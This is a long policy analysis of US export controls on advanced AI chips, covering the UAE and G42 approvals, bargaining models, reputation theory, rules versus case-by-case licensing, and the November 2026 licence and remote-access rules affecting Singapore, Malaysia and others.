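The case for a link between the money and the chip approvals is circumstantial. Tahnoon wanted chips, his associates paid the president's family, and he later got chips. In an August letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren adds that the Emirati investors took seats on World Liberty's board and that Tahnoon reportedly sought chip approvals in meetings with US officials after the investment.

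G42 got its first licence ten months after the sale, and for far fewer chips than it had wanted, which counts somewhat against the idea that the stake bought the chips outright. The UAE had also offered the United States a huge investment programme, and by July 2026 it was a wartime partner. Either could explain the approvals without any private motive. But the payment could still have determined which side won an argument inside the administration. Politico's account of officials overruling their staff is consistent with that, but it is equally consistent with a president wanting to reward an ally.

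The credibility of export controls depends more on what foreign governments believe than on what a court could prove. The 49 per cent stake was secret in 2025, so they could not have drawn any lesson from it then. But MGX's use of USD1 was public by May, and in September 2025 the New York Times published an investigation that examined the chip and cryptocurrency deals together. Democrats cite that investigation in a request for hearings published by the Senate Banking Committee. From September on, a foreign official could reasonably suspect that doing business with the president's family might help. A denial does little to remove that suspicion unless the administration also shows how it reached its decisions.

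More evidence may emerge in 2027. *State of WLFI* (WLFireside, 2026), a newsletter hostile to World Liberty, notes that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and may soon control the committees that could investigate. House Democrats have already asked financial regulators to examine the company (Terrett, 2026, *Democrats Call for World Liberty Probe, Seek Delay in Bank Charter Approval*), although their immediate reason was USD1's temporary fall below a dollar in late November.

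### When does it pay to hold out?

A simple example shows how a precedent could weaken Washington's position with other buyers. Suppose that access to advanced AI chips is worth 100 to a government, and that it would lose 60 by making the security concession Washington asks for, such as replacing Chinese network equipment and admitting inspectors. If it agrees, it gains 100 − 60 = 40.

If it refuses, it can wait and hope that Washington gives way. Waiting reduces the value of access to 90. Let *q* be the government's estimate of the probability that access will come without the concession. Refusing is then worth 90*q*, and the government complies only if

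100 − 60 > 90*q*.

So *q* must be below 40 ÷ 90, or about 0.44. A government that sees an even chance of getting the chips anyway will refuse. If it loses only 30 by making the concession, the threshold rises to 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78, and the same government will agree.

The numbers are invented, but rearranging the condition shows that the largest concession the government will accept is 100 − 90*q*. That is 91 when *q* is 0.1 and 55 when *q* is 0.5. A precedent that raises *q* therefore reduces how much security Washington can ask for, but doesn't make the controls collapse.

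The example favors Washington too much in one respect, because it assumes that a government that refuses and guesses wrong gets nothing. In practice, the government could probably still give in later. If doing so cost 60 and brought access worth 90, refusing would be worth 90*q* + 30(1 − *q*). The government would then comply at once only if *q* were below about 0.17, so an offer with a deadline gives Washington much more leverage than one that stays open.

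It is too harsh in another respect, because the UAE's way around the security concession cost money. Suppose a government can avoid the concession by making an investment that costs it 20, paid only if the chips arrive. Holding out is then worth 70*q*, and the threshold rises from 0.44 to about 0.57. The cost was probably low for Abu Dhabi, which was already a large investor in American technology. A middle-income country could not make a similar investment at any reasonable price, so the Emirati deal gives it much less reason to hold out.

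### Do reputations carry over?

The fourth premise holds only if other governments treat a US decision about the UAE as a guide to how the US will treat them. Political scientists have debated for decades whether reputations work this way, mostly in studies of war.

In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer examined crises between the European powers before the First World War and concluded that leaders worry too much about looking weak. He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to the other side's character, and behaviour they welcome to its circumstances. A government that wants American chips has reason to welcome the Emirati deal, so on Mercer's theory it would attribute the deal to Gulf money or the war with Iran, not to a general American tendency to give way. An ally that wants strict controls on China would dislike the deal and be more likely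 to see it as typical of Washington. If Mercer is right, any damage to US credibility is more likely to appear among the countries that help enforce the controls than among those seeking chips.

Daryl Press was even more sceptical. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he studied the crises that led to the Second World War and the Cold War confrontations over Berlin and Cuba. He found that leaders judged a threat by the other side's power and interests at the time, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. A chip buyer that thought this way would consider what Washington wants from it today and largely ignore how Washington treated the UAE.

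*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of international disputes by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found instead that countries that had backed down in the past were more likely to face new challenges. It also points out that leaders may consider an opponent's record when deciding whether to start a crisis, so research that studies only crises that occurred misses the cases in which reputation deterred a challenge.

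The later evidence on whether reputation matters is stronger, but it doesn't settle how widely the UAE's case applies to other countries. Past conduct should be a better guide to chip licensing than to threats of war, because BIS makes many decisions under the same regulations, while a government's earlier crisis may have been decades ago. But few countries can offer what the UAE offered, so the deals are most likely to affect governments that resemble it, with cheap energy, a sovereign wealth fund and military value to the United States. Saudi Arabia and Qatar fit that description, but most countries that want AI chips don't.

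Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) argues that governments threaten adversaries with sanctions more readily than friends, but win more concessions from friends. A friendly state expects fewer future disputes, so it worries less that a concession now will be used against it later. Washington applied this kind of pressure when it withheld chips from the Gulf until security improved, and G42's break with Huawei suggests that it worked. By Drezner's logic, Washington may have given up a good chance of winning further security concessions, which makes it harder to see why it asked for so few in July 2026.

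### Has anyone asked for the same terms?

If the critics are right, other governments should be citing the UAE when they negotiate. None appears to have done so in public.

Israel is the most obvious candidate, but its best-known request came three months before the Gulf framework. Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for a waiver from the diffusion rule's chip limits in February 2025. Israeli officials did notice how the Gulf fared. In May 2025, while Saudi Arabia negotiated directly with Washington, a senior source told Globes that the United States was "not very open to talks with Israel on the matter". But Israel was then offering to compromise on its own export controls, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

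Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) notes that no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's new status. That gives Saudi Arabia a better reason to ask for similar treatment now. Saudi officials may well have done so privately, but the documented Saudi efforts are the attempts to meet American security requirements in 2024 and the talks about data-centre access in May 2025. Both came before the July rule, so they are little evidence of its effect.

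The UAE itself is the clearest example of a government using a precedent. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Wall Street Journal, Emirati officials pointed to India, which had gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. But India also belonged to most of the multilateral export control regimes, and the UAE got the same country group without meeting that more demanding condition. The next applicant can cite the UAE just as selectively, leaving out the years G42 spent removing Chinese equipment. In her August letter, Warren asked Lutnick whether BIS planned to admit any more countries from outside the regimes to the group.

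Supporters of the Gulf deals see the precedent as a benefit. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the region's AI partnerships as "setting a precedent for other regions to follow", on the grounds that the United States needs computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China. On that view, requests for similar deals are a sign of success, as long as those deals include the security terms.

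There is even less evidence that governments are resisting security demands because of the Gulf deals. The EU promised to adopt US security standards for chips three months after the Gulf framework. But it made that promise before the July 2026 rule, which is the better example of access without new security commitments. Five months is also a short time for the rule's effects to show, especially when officials negotiate in private. So the third premise is plainly true, while the fourth is plausible for a few countries and unproven for the rest.

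### Are export controls meant to be bargained with?

A defender of the deals can accept most of these facts and still reject the critics' conclusion, because export controls are partly a bargaining tool. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's rules, lets the government restrict exports to advance its foreign policy as well as to protect national security. If Washington could never relax a control, foreign governments would have no reason to offer anything in exchange. The Microsoft agreement of 2024 was a bargain, and even the diffusion rule let a country double its cap if its government signed an arrangement with Washington.

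The critics mostly accept that Washington may trade chip access for something it wants. Just Security objects that the administration asked "for so little in return" for the UAE's new status, and Warren and Khanna object to who may have received payment. Neither objection implies that such trades are always wrong.

The reply shows that relaxing the controls does not always weaken them, but it does not justify every trade. Security concessions reduce the danger that led Washington to restrict the chips, while investment leaves that danger unchanged. Accepting investment also changes what other buyers will offer, because they will usually choose to invest if that is easier than meeting security requirements.

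Foreign policy support is a more respectable reason to relax controls, since the law allows for it and Washington has long given military partners easier access to arms. But BIS did not have to reward Emirati help against Iran with chips. It could have relaxed controls only on the military items in the July rule, or exempted G42 from chip licences only if the company kept its monitoring systems running and let BIS see the results.

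The US government will have another chance to set terms for G42 when the company's approval expires in April 2027. A new American owner could improve oversight, but other governments could more easily copy published security conditions, because any of them can install monitoring and few have a national AI company that American investors want to buy.

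## What is the case for deciding country by country?

Defenders of the Gulf deals argue that Washington gets more by negotiating with each buyer than by ranking countries in advance. When BIS dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" to replace it, but BIS went on deciding Gulf licences one at a time. There are good reasons for working this way that don't depend on the investment pledges the White House advertises.

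### What negotiation offers

The diffusion rule offended friendly governments and committed Washington to caps very early. In January 2025 BIS set them for three years without knowing how good chips would become, or that the UAE would be helping the United States in a war with Iran by 2026. Officials who decide on licences later have more information. In autumn 2025 BIS licensed American companies in the UAE first, then gave G42 about a third of the annual share it had expected. A single cap for the whole country could not have distinguished between those companies and G42.

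Individual licences can also fit the conditions to the buyer. Chavez compares Gulf projects that look similar in press releases but differ in who controls the machines. Microsoft runs its own cloud software inside G42's buildings, so Washington can require Microsoft to screen the customers and hold it responsible if it doesn't. Humain planned to own and run its Nvidia data centres itself. Without an American operator, Washington would need inspection rights or monitoring built into the servers. A worldwide standard strict enough for Humain would be stricter than necessary for a university in Lausanne.

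Negotiation also lets Washington make a believable offer, without which a threat to deny chips does little. Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the other side trusts that it will escape punishment by complying. The government in the earlier example values access to chips at 100 and would lose 60 by making the security concession. That example assumed Washington would certainly deliver the chips. If the government instead puts the probability of delivery at *r*, complying is worth 100*r* − 60. Even if refusing would get it nothing, it has no reason to comply unless *r* is above 0.6. The diffusion rule named no route into the top tier, so it gave middle-tier governments little reason to think *r* was high. A negotiated agreement can spell out what the buyer will get and when.

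The last claim is that Washington can later cut off buyers who depend on American technology. Supporters quoted by Just Security say the deals tied Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to American AI and pulled them out of the "arms of China". The Middle East Institute notes that an advanced AI chip stays near the top of the range only briefly before the next generation appears. A buyer who wants to keep up must therefore keep ordering, and Washington can refuse any order. But chips already delivered would keep working, so a cut-off would hurt G42 less in its first month than in its second year. Chavez considers revoking licences a poor remedy because it is expensive and politically damaging, and comes after the harm is done. Gulf money also helps finance American AI companies, which gives Abu Dhabi some leverage.

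China could not have met the Gulf's demand for AI chips in 2025, although the administration justified moving quickly by saying that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not. Just Security cites estimates that SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that produces Huawei's AI chips, would make about 400,000 of them that year. That is fewer than the 500,000 better chips a year reported for the UAE alone, and China needed most of its own output. The first announced deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved 3,000. Defenders of the deals often claim both that Washington had great leverage and that it needed to hurry, but these claims conflict. Haste made sense if the Gulf states could easily have turned to Huawei, but then Washington could not have demanded much. If they had nowhere else to go, Washington had great leverage and could take its time.

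### G42 gives up Huawei

The best evidence for the leverage claim is what happened to G42. The company's technology infrastructure had come from Huawei, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Fortune (2023), and Biden administration officials were pressing it to cut such ties. The CIA had written a classified report on its chief executive, Peng Xiao. G42 also had links to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, and the biotechnology firm BGI Genomics.

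In December 2023, weeks after the licence requirement for the Gulf took effect, G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times (Fortune, 2023). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, called the partnership a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*). Lim also cites a Bloomberg report that G42 was selling its Chinese stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology such as Nvidia chips.

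This was a large concession, since G42 had to replace equipment it already used and give up business in China. The public evidence that it kept its promises is uneven:

| Commitment | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei equipment | Chavez reports that G42 did so | A published inspection |
| Sell stakes in Chinese companies | G42 gave them up, but its China fund went to another Abu Dhabi firm | Who controls and profits from the holdings now |
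| Keep Chinese customers off Microsoft's technology | Customer checks, with a joint committee to review them | Any published findings |
| Let Americans monitor its chips | One system in use and another in a pilot | A published duty to keep them running |

The sale of the Chinese stakes is the most doubtful item. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report, argues that G42 tried to obscure its ties to Beijing by moving its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. It cites a July 2024 Bloomberg article about Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment company, taking over G42's China fund. The transfer separated the company that buys the chips from the Chinese investments, but it did much less to separate Abu Dhabi from them. It would not reassure a government that worries more about Emirati loyalties than about one company's holdings.

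The most alarming report about G42 does not show that it broke its promises. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, discusses a Financial Times story about G42's reported link to flight software for China's PL-15 and PL-17 missiles. Despite the "New" in the paper's title, the intelligence dates from 2022, before G42 made any promises, and FDD acknowledges that nobody has confirmed the report. The report is a good reason to check whether G42 keeps its promises, but it is weaker support for FDD's suggestion that Washington consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

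Some American officials remained unconvinced. After the November 2025 licences, a former senior official told Middle East Eye, "I don't think the UAE is going to be loyal to the US." That is one anonymous opinion, but inspections could have done more than assurances to address that doubt.

#### What Microsoft can enforce

Only the two companies are parties to the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement behind Microsoft's investment, although both governments had a say in the negotiations. The companies have not released the text, but Chavez describes a joint compliance committee meant to meet every quarter, financial penalties for breaches, and arbitration in London so that Microsoft would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", which would physically separate the chips and the weights of AI models from the rest of the data centre.

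The agreement has two weaknesses as a safeguard for the United States. It appears to cover only systems that Microsoft runs, not chips that G42 buys for itself. Microsoft also has to enforce it against a company in which it has invested $1.5 billion.

Accounts also differ on whether giving up Huawei was part of the bargain. FDD describes the removal of Huawei equipment as a concession the Biden administration obtained before letting Microsoft invest. Chavez writes that G42 removed the equipment and sold its stakes voluntarily, going beyond the agreement. Both may be right if G42 made the promise to officials but the contract did not include it. In that case, Microsoft could not take G42 to arbitration for going back to Huawei, and Washington would have to respond by refusing or withdrawing chips.

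The G42 case therefore supports the claim that an offer of chips, backed by a threat to withhold them, can change a company's behaviour. It is weaker evidence for deciding country by country. The pressure began with a rule that covered the whole Gulf, and according to the Senate Banking Democrats, officials had also considered putting G42 on the Entity List. A published standard that barred Chinese equipment could have imposed the same requirement.

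Later negotiations won less from the Gulf states. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment urged Washington to require them to stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries in exchange for chips. The terms published since then contain no such promise.

### What it costs to decide one at a time

G42's experience also shows how slow the process is. The company announced its break with Chinese suppliers in December 2023, received its own licence 23 months later and had its first chips by May 2026. G42 did get some benefit earlier, because Microsoft received permission in September 2024 to install chips in G42's buildings. But another company deciding whether to remove its Huawei servers would notice the delay and lower its estimate of *r*.

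The Carnegie Endowment explains why such delays are hard to avoid. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each vote to refuse a licence or attach conditions. If their staff disagree, the dispute goes to more senior officials and, in theory, up to the president. This process can work for a few very large projects, but Carnegie calls it "a recipe for exporting nothing at all" when officials face thousands of applications from dozens of countries with no general policy to guide them. It notes that the Biden administration took months to help arrange the Microsoft deal and never reached a broader agreement with the UAE.

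Staff who review one application at a time can also miss the cumulative effect, which Chavez calls "drift." In Chavez's example, a Gulf operator with 100,000 licensed chips adds a few thousand more, then extra power and cooling, then another building. Each change looks minor and complies with the rules. After several rounds, the site is far larger than anything US officials have assessed, and no single step has prompted them to review it as a whole.

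Secrecy makes it hard for other governments to learn from each deal. They cannot, for example, read the security requirements in G42's licence. Chavez argues that Washington alienates allies by rarely explaining whether it is restricting a country because of its politics, its safeguards or how it would use the chips. The diffusion rule had the same fault, so sorting countries into tiers would not fix it.

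Individual decisions also invite lobbying, because one approval can be worth billions of dollars to one company. Companies also lobby over general rules, as Nvidia and Oracle did over the diffusion rule, but a general rule at least treats competitors the same way. The July 2026 notice, by contrast, promised favourable review to a single Emirati investor, MGX. The government can also profit from its own approvals. Chavez cites President Trump's announcement in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD could get licences to sell certain chips to China if they paid the government 15 per cent of the revenue.

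Individual deals may be no easier to reverse than rules. Just Security doubted that the hurried Gulf agreements would survive a change of party in Congress and the White House, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight. But the next administration abandoned the diffusion rule, a formal regulation, within four months. Only a law passed by Congress would protect buyers much better than either a deal or a regulation.

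### Rules versus discretion

Even if BIS had enough honest, well-informed staff to make the best decision in every case, a fixed rule could still produce better results. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explain why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper mainly about monetary policy. Their example is a flood plain where the government does not want anyone to build, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is sensible. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted.

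The same can happen with chips. Suppose Washington gains 10 from selling to a buyer that has made the security concession, 3 from selling to one that has not, and nothing if it refuses to sell. Washington then does better to sell to a buyer that has not complied than to refuse. Buyers can work this out, so none of them complies, and Washington gains 3 from each.

Now suppose a binding rule forbids sales to buyers that have not complied. If a share *s* of buyers would then comply, Washington gains an average of 10*s* per buyer, which is more than the 3 it gains under discretion as long as *s* is above 0.3. With ten buyers, six of whom would comply, the rule is worth 60 and discretion 30, even though the rule makes Washington refuse four sales it would have liked to make.

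These figures are invented, but the example shows what the disagreement depends on. If selling without safeguards would do more harm than good, Washington would refuse anyway, and its threat would be believable without a rule. A rule is needed for credibility only when an unsafe sale looks better than no sale. Officials who say that Huawei will fill any gap are claiming that it does, which gives buyers less reason to offer safeguards. The share *s* also matters. If most buyers could turn to China, few would comply with a strict rule, and discretion would be the better policy.

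The Abu Dhabi campus has made it harder for the US to refuse the chips. G42 is building part of it for OpenAI, so a refusal would now hurt an American company too. A government that wanted to stay free to refuse would have settled the security terms before announcing the campus.

Defenders of discretion can fairly reply that a government that decides many cases can build a reputation for firmness. Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983, again for monetary policy, that concern for its reputation can stop a government from taking the easy option each time, and so partly substitute for a binding rule. But this works only if other buyers can see what Washington demanded and whether it gave way, which secret licence conditions prevent. If BIS did insist on strict terms from G42 in 2025, it gained little reputation for firmness by doing so.

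In monetary policy, many countries have also dealt with the problem by leaving the decision to an independent central bank, which has less to gain from giving way. US chip controls have moved toward political control instead. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November 2026 rule. BIS's career staff reportedly warned against the July rule, and the administration went ahead anyway. An advantage of political control is that elected leaders can weigh a war or a trade deal against the risk of losing chips, but the same pressures lead governments to make exceptions.

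### The July rule is not case-by-case licensing

The arguments above for individual licences apply to the 2025 approvals but do not justify the July 2026 rule, which ended individual review for the recipients it names. Under the Federal Register notice, BIS decides once whether to list a company and ordinarily does not review its chip orders after that.

BIS therefore gave up the main advantages of licensing for these buyers, which were setting conditions on each order and slowing deliveries while it looked into a problem. It keeps some leverage because it can remove companies from the list or let G42's approval lapse. The arrangement most resembles the approved-company route in the diffusion rule, but without that route's caps and published security standards.

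The best defence of the chip list is probably that buyers who prove themselves deserve easier terms. The prospect of joining them would give other companies a reason to behave well, and BIS staff would have more time for riskier applications. This principle is reasonable, but the list can encourage good behaviour only if other companies know what standards the listed buyers met. BIS didn't say which standards G42 had met when it added the company to the list.

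### Published criteria, individual decisions

Several analysts want to keep individual decisions but make the basis for them public. Chavez has the most detailed plan. Washington would judge each case on four published tests:

- how closely the country's interests match those of the United States
- what the buyer will use the chips for
- whether the country's institutions can enforce safeguards
- how large the project is

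Close allies would get access by default if they met basic safeguards, such as excluding Chinese hardware, while riskier buyers would face outside audits and continuous monitoring. Agreements between governments would set the limits, and contracts like Microsoft's would put them into practice. For the largest or riskiest projects, Chavez would consider requiring approval under BIS's existing programme for trusted data centres, which gives the US government audit and inspection rights. No Gulf company appeared to have joined that programme by October 2025, perhaps because its requirements were so strict. Chavez would simplify the requirements and eventually let close allies help run the programme.

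The plan would deal with drift because it treats size as a risk in itself. But its first test would restrain Washington much less than the other three, because an official could call almost any useful partner "aligned", including one that had just made a large investment.

The Middle East Institute wants the Commerce Department to publish the requirements it set for G42 and Humain, which would let other countries copy the arrangement. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) asks for more. It wants stringent physical and cyber safeguards in place before any new export programme begins, and priority for close allies and partners with a good record of cooperation.

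The Carnegie Endowment would keep tiers but tell governments that they can move up. It would not specify exactly which reforms would be enough, because some vagueness preserves bargaining power. A government that knows five measures will suffice has no reason to offer a sixth. Kydland and Prescott's argument supports specifying them, since a government that doesn't know the minimum has an incentive to test how little Washington will accept. A sensible compromise would be to publish the minimum security conditions and leave quantities, timing and any further concessions to negotiation.

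The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already written a rule of this kind. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on H200s and similar chips for China, set public conditions. According to Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory, and show safeguards on customer identity and remote access. Two months earlier, BIS had licensed better chips for G42 but kept the requirements private.

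Published conditions can still be lenient. The January rule, for example, spelled out the controls on China but loosened them too. A president could also waive published conditions for a favoured buyer. But if BIS had to announce and explain each waiver, other governments could at least tell an exception from a change of policy.

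## Why do Singapore and Malaysia now need licences when named UAE buyers do not?

In June 2026 a Singaporean cloud company could import advanced AI chips without a licence, but G42 could not. By the end of November the reverse was true. BIS exempted G42 and the other approved entities in the UAE in July. It then introduced a licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil in its interim final rule of 19 November, which also formally ended the diffusion rule's tiers.

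BIS gave the reason that the five countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which it calls "unacceptable" later in the rule. But the UAE is a trading hub too, and in July BIS mentioned the danger that smuggling networks would exploit the country's new status and transport links, according to the Federal Register notice. Risk alone may therefore not explain why the rules became looser for the UAE and stricter for Singapore within little more than four months.

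### The licence requirement for the five countries

The new requirement depends on the destination, so it applies to almost every buyer in the five countries. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a Malaysian university, a Singaporean bank or a Thai data-centre company, no matter how good the buyer's record is.

The main exception is for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these companies must file monthly reports, but Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, which for a new American data centre in Malaysia would usually be the server maker.

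Suppose two companies in the Malaysian state of Johor each order 2,000 GB300s to rent to local banks. The one owned by investors in Kuala Lumpur has to wait for a licence, which can take months, while the one with a parent in Texas can have its order shipped at once, provided someone files the reports. BIS can defend this distinction because American courts can reach the Texas parent's assets and executives. Still, the Malaysian-owned company loses time to a competitor for a reason it can't control.

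The commerce secretary can also add any country to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary gives the Departments of Defense and Energy no role in this decision.

BIS also threatens governments. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and consider:

- restrictions on imports from them
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
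- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved

These threats raise the penalty, *F*, in the earlier condition for deterrence and apply it to governments as well as traders. Import restrictions could cost a country like Malaysia far more than its companies earn from diverted chips. But the summary includes no test for tolerating evasion, so a government can't tell whether a slow prosecution would count. Carrying out the threat would also raise US import costs and damage relations with the country, which gives governments some reason to doubt that Washington would do it.

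Chip designers face a separate change. Under an existing BIS rule, a factory that makes advanced processors must presume they are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence. A Singaporean start-up that designs its own processor and has it made in Taiwan may therefore find the factory more cautious, even if it never buys anything from Nvidia.

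### Controlling rentals through the chips

The second control covers remote access, and BIS had to design it around its own earlier advice. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent chips to a Shanghai company that would have needed a licence to buy them.

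The November rule regulates chips rather than the rental of their computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows, when it ships, that the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule also applies when a chip's use changes after delivery. If an operator buys servers for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company on a large scale, the operator needs a licence, even if the servers never move.

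"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The limit applies to the computing that Chinese customers get, so even a very large data centre can rent them a few hundred chips without exceeding it. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. It also equals somewhere between 150 and 250 GB300s, less than 1 per cent of the 35,000 that BIS authorised for G42 in 2025.

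Several sites count as one if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster defines as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. Each site provides about 11 million points, which is under the limit, but the company has 7,000 H100s in total. If the operator linked the sites, they would provide about 111 million points, more than nine times the limit. The company would struggle to train one very large model across the unconnected sites, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly, but it could run finished models on them without much trouble. The control therefore restricts training more than use, although BIS says it is concerned about both.

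Other parts of the control are strict. The EAR normally don't cover a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. That exemption doesn't apply here, so restricted chips are still covered when they are built into a server in Thailand. BIS also expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly, which should make it harder for a Chinese company to rent through a local subsidiary or a shell company.

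BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what online shoppers and social media users see, because it considers them less dangerous. The distinction makes sense in principle but is difficult to enforce. The same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing.

BIS will also review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. A Chinese company that wants to rent 5,000 H100s in Johor therefore has some chance of approval, much as buyers of H200s in China have had since January.

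Data centres that were already above the limit have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Operators can point to the 2009 advice and to BIS's assurance in May that they could keep using their chips for the time being. BIS has a good case for closing the gap, but a weaker one for suggesting that earlier rentals broke the rules.

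### Does the rental control apply in Abu Dhabi?

The new rental control almost certainly applies to approved entities in the UAE. They are still subject to Part 744 of the EAR, where BIS placed the control as § 744.24, and it covers data centres "wherever located". Nvidia therefore needs a licence to supply G42 if it knows that G42 will rent Chinese companies more computing power than the limit allows. The same applies to Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, because the exception for American companies covers the five-country requirement, not the rental control.

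This answers much of Just Security's criticism that limits on Chinese remote access had lapsed with the licences. The new control also appears to cover chips that G42 received before July, since it applies when an operator changes how it uses its existing chips. For the four months in between, the main protections were G42's own compliance rules and its agreement with Microsoft.

But the November rule doesn't restore the audits and inspections that a licence could require. The rental control forbids one kind of business and relies on the parties to notice when they are doing it.

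The gap in reporting requirements is particularly odd. Monthly reports are required when Oracle receives chips in Malaysia, but the July rule describes no such reports for G42, a state-backed foreign company that once relied on Huawei. BIS could close this gap by applying the same reporting condition to approved entities in the UAE, which would add little to their work.

The exemption for recommender systems also matters in Abu Dhabi because G42 used to have links to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on that kind of software. The rental control would apparently let G42 rent ByteDance any number of chips for recommending videos without a licence. BIS would then have to trust what both companies said about how the chips were being used.

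The November rule also leaves untouched Chris McGuire's objections about the chip shortage and competition with American cloud companies.

### Six countries under three systems

The diffusion rule put Poland, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the same tier. They have since moved apart:

| Country | 2025 tiers, never enforced | Non-enforcement, May 2025 to November 2026 | December 2026 |
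|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Middle tier, with a cap of about 50,000 H100s | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Israel | Same | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Singapore | Same | No licence needed | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Malaysia | Same | No licence needed | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Same | Licence needed | Licence needed |
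| UAE | Same | Licence needed; from July 2026, not for approved entities | Licence needed, except for approved entities |

The last two columns leave out buyers with a parent company in China or another D:5 country. Those buyers needed a licence in every location throughout the period. A commentary on BIS's May 2026 guidance, published on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' notes, listed Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as places where such buyers would still need one, so the three countries seemed to pose similar problems at that point.

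The December entry for the UAE is partly inferred. The licence requirement for unlisted Emirati buyers of the most powerful chips depended on a part of the diffusion rule that BIS deleted in November. Neither BIS's announcement nor its summary of the November rule suggests that BIS meant to exempt every buyer in the UAE, so a replacement requirement presumably exists.

A supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a Microsoft data centre in Riyadh. It needs only the reports for one in Johor, and neither for one in Abu Dhabi. Malaysia is therefore still an easier place than Saudi Arabia for American companies to build, even after the new rule, though the two countries now look much the same for local companies.

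The table also shows that Poland and Israel gained little from their complaints in 2025. Neither needed a licence under the 2023 rule or needs one now. Treatment changed most for the UAE, which negotiated, and for the five countries that BIS identified as diversion risks.

### Singapore's reply and the data centres

Singapore answered within a day of the announcement. Two ministries, one for digital development and the other for energy, trade and industry, said jointly that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was also in contact with the US authorities. A government spokesperson told the press that the country was "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and did not condone companies "using their association with Singapore"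 to get around other countries' laws.

Singapore's statement is much milder than those of Polish ministers in January 2025, who objected to Poland's rank among allies. Singapore defended its reputation as a place to do business, while leaving open that some companies may have abused that reputation. This is a sensible reply for a government that wants an exemption, because it treats the problem as one of particular companies and not of Singapore as a whole. BIS accepted this distinction for the UAE when it approved buyers by name.

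Singapore has an advantage over the governments that complained in 2025, because BIS has given it a reason. A government can respond to a diversion problem with better customs checks, prosecutions and company registration rules. But BIS doesn't say in its summary of the new rule how much improvement would be enough. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, summarised the earlier diffusion rule as offering access to destinations "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". BIS's summary of the new rule includes no such offer to the five.

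The rule could have a large effect on data centres in South-east Asia. Its text does not support the stronger warning by Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, that it could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. American companies can keep building there, and Oracle's planned project in Malaysia, for example, should qualify for the exception. Local companies can too, if they get licences and find customers outside China. Projects with non-American owners and large Chinese customers are most at risk, because they need permission under both controls.

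Whether Garekar is right depends on how many projects fit that description. One project that may well be in trouble is a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, Johor, which Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was still building in October. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips, so its suppliers could hardly count on getting a licence.

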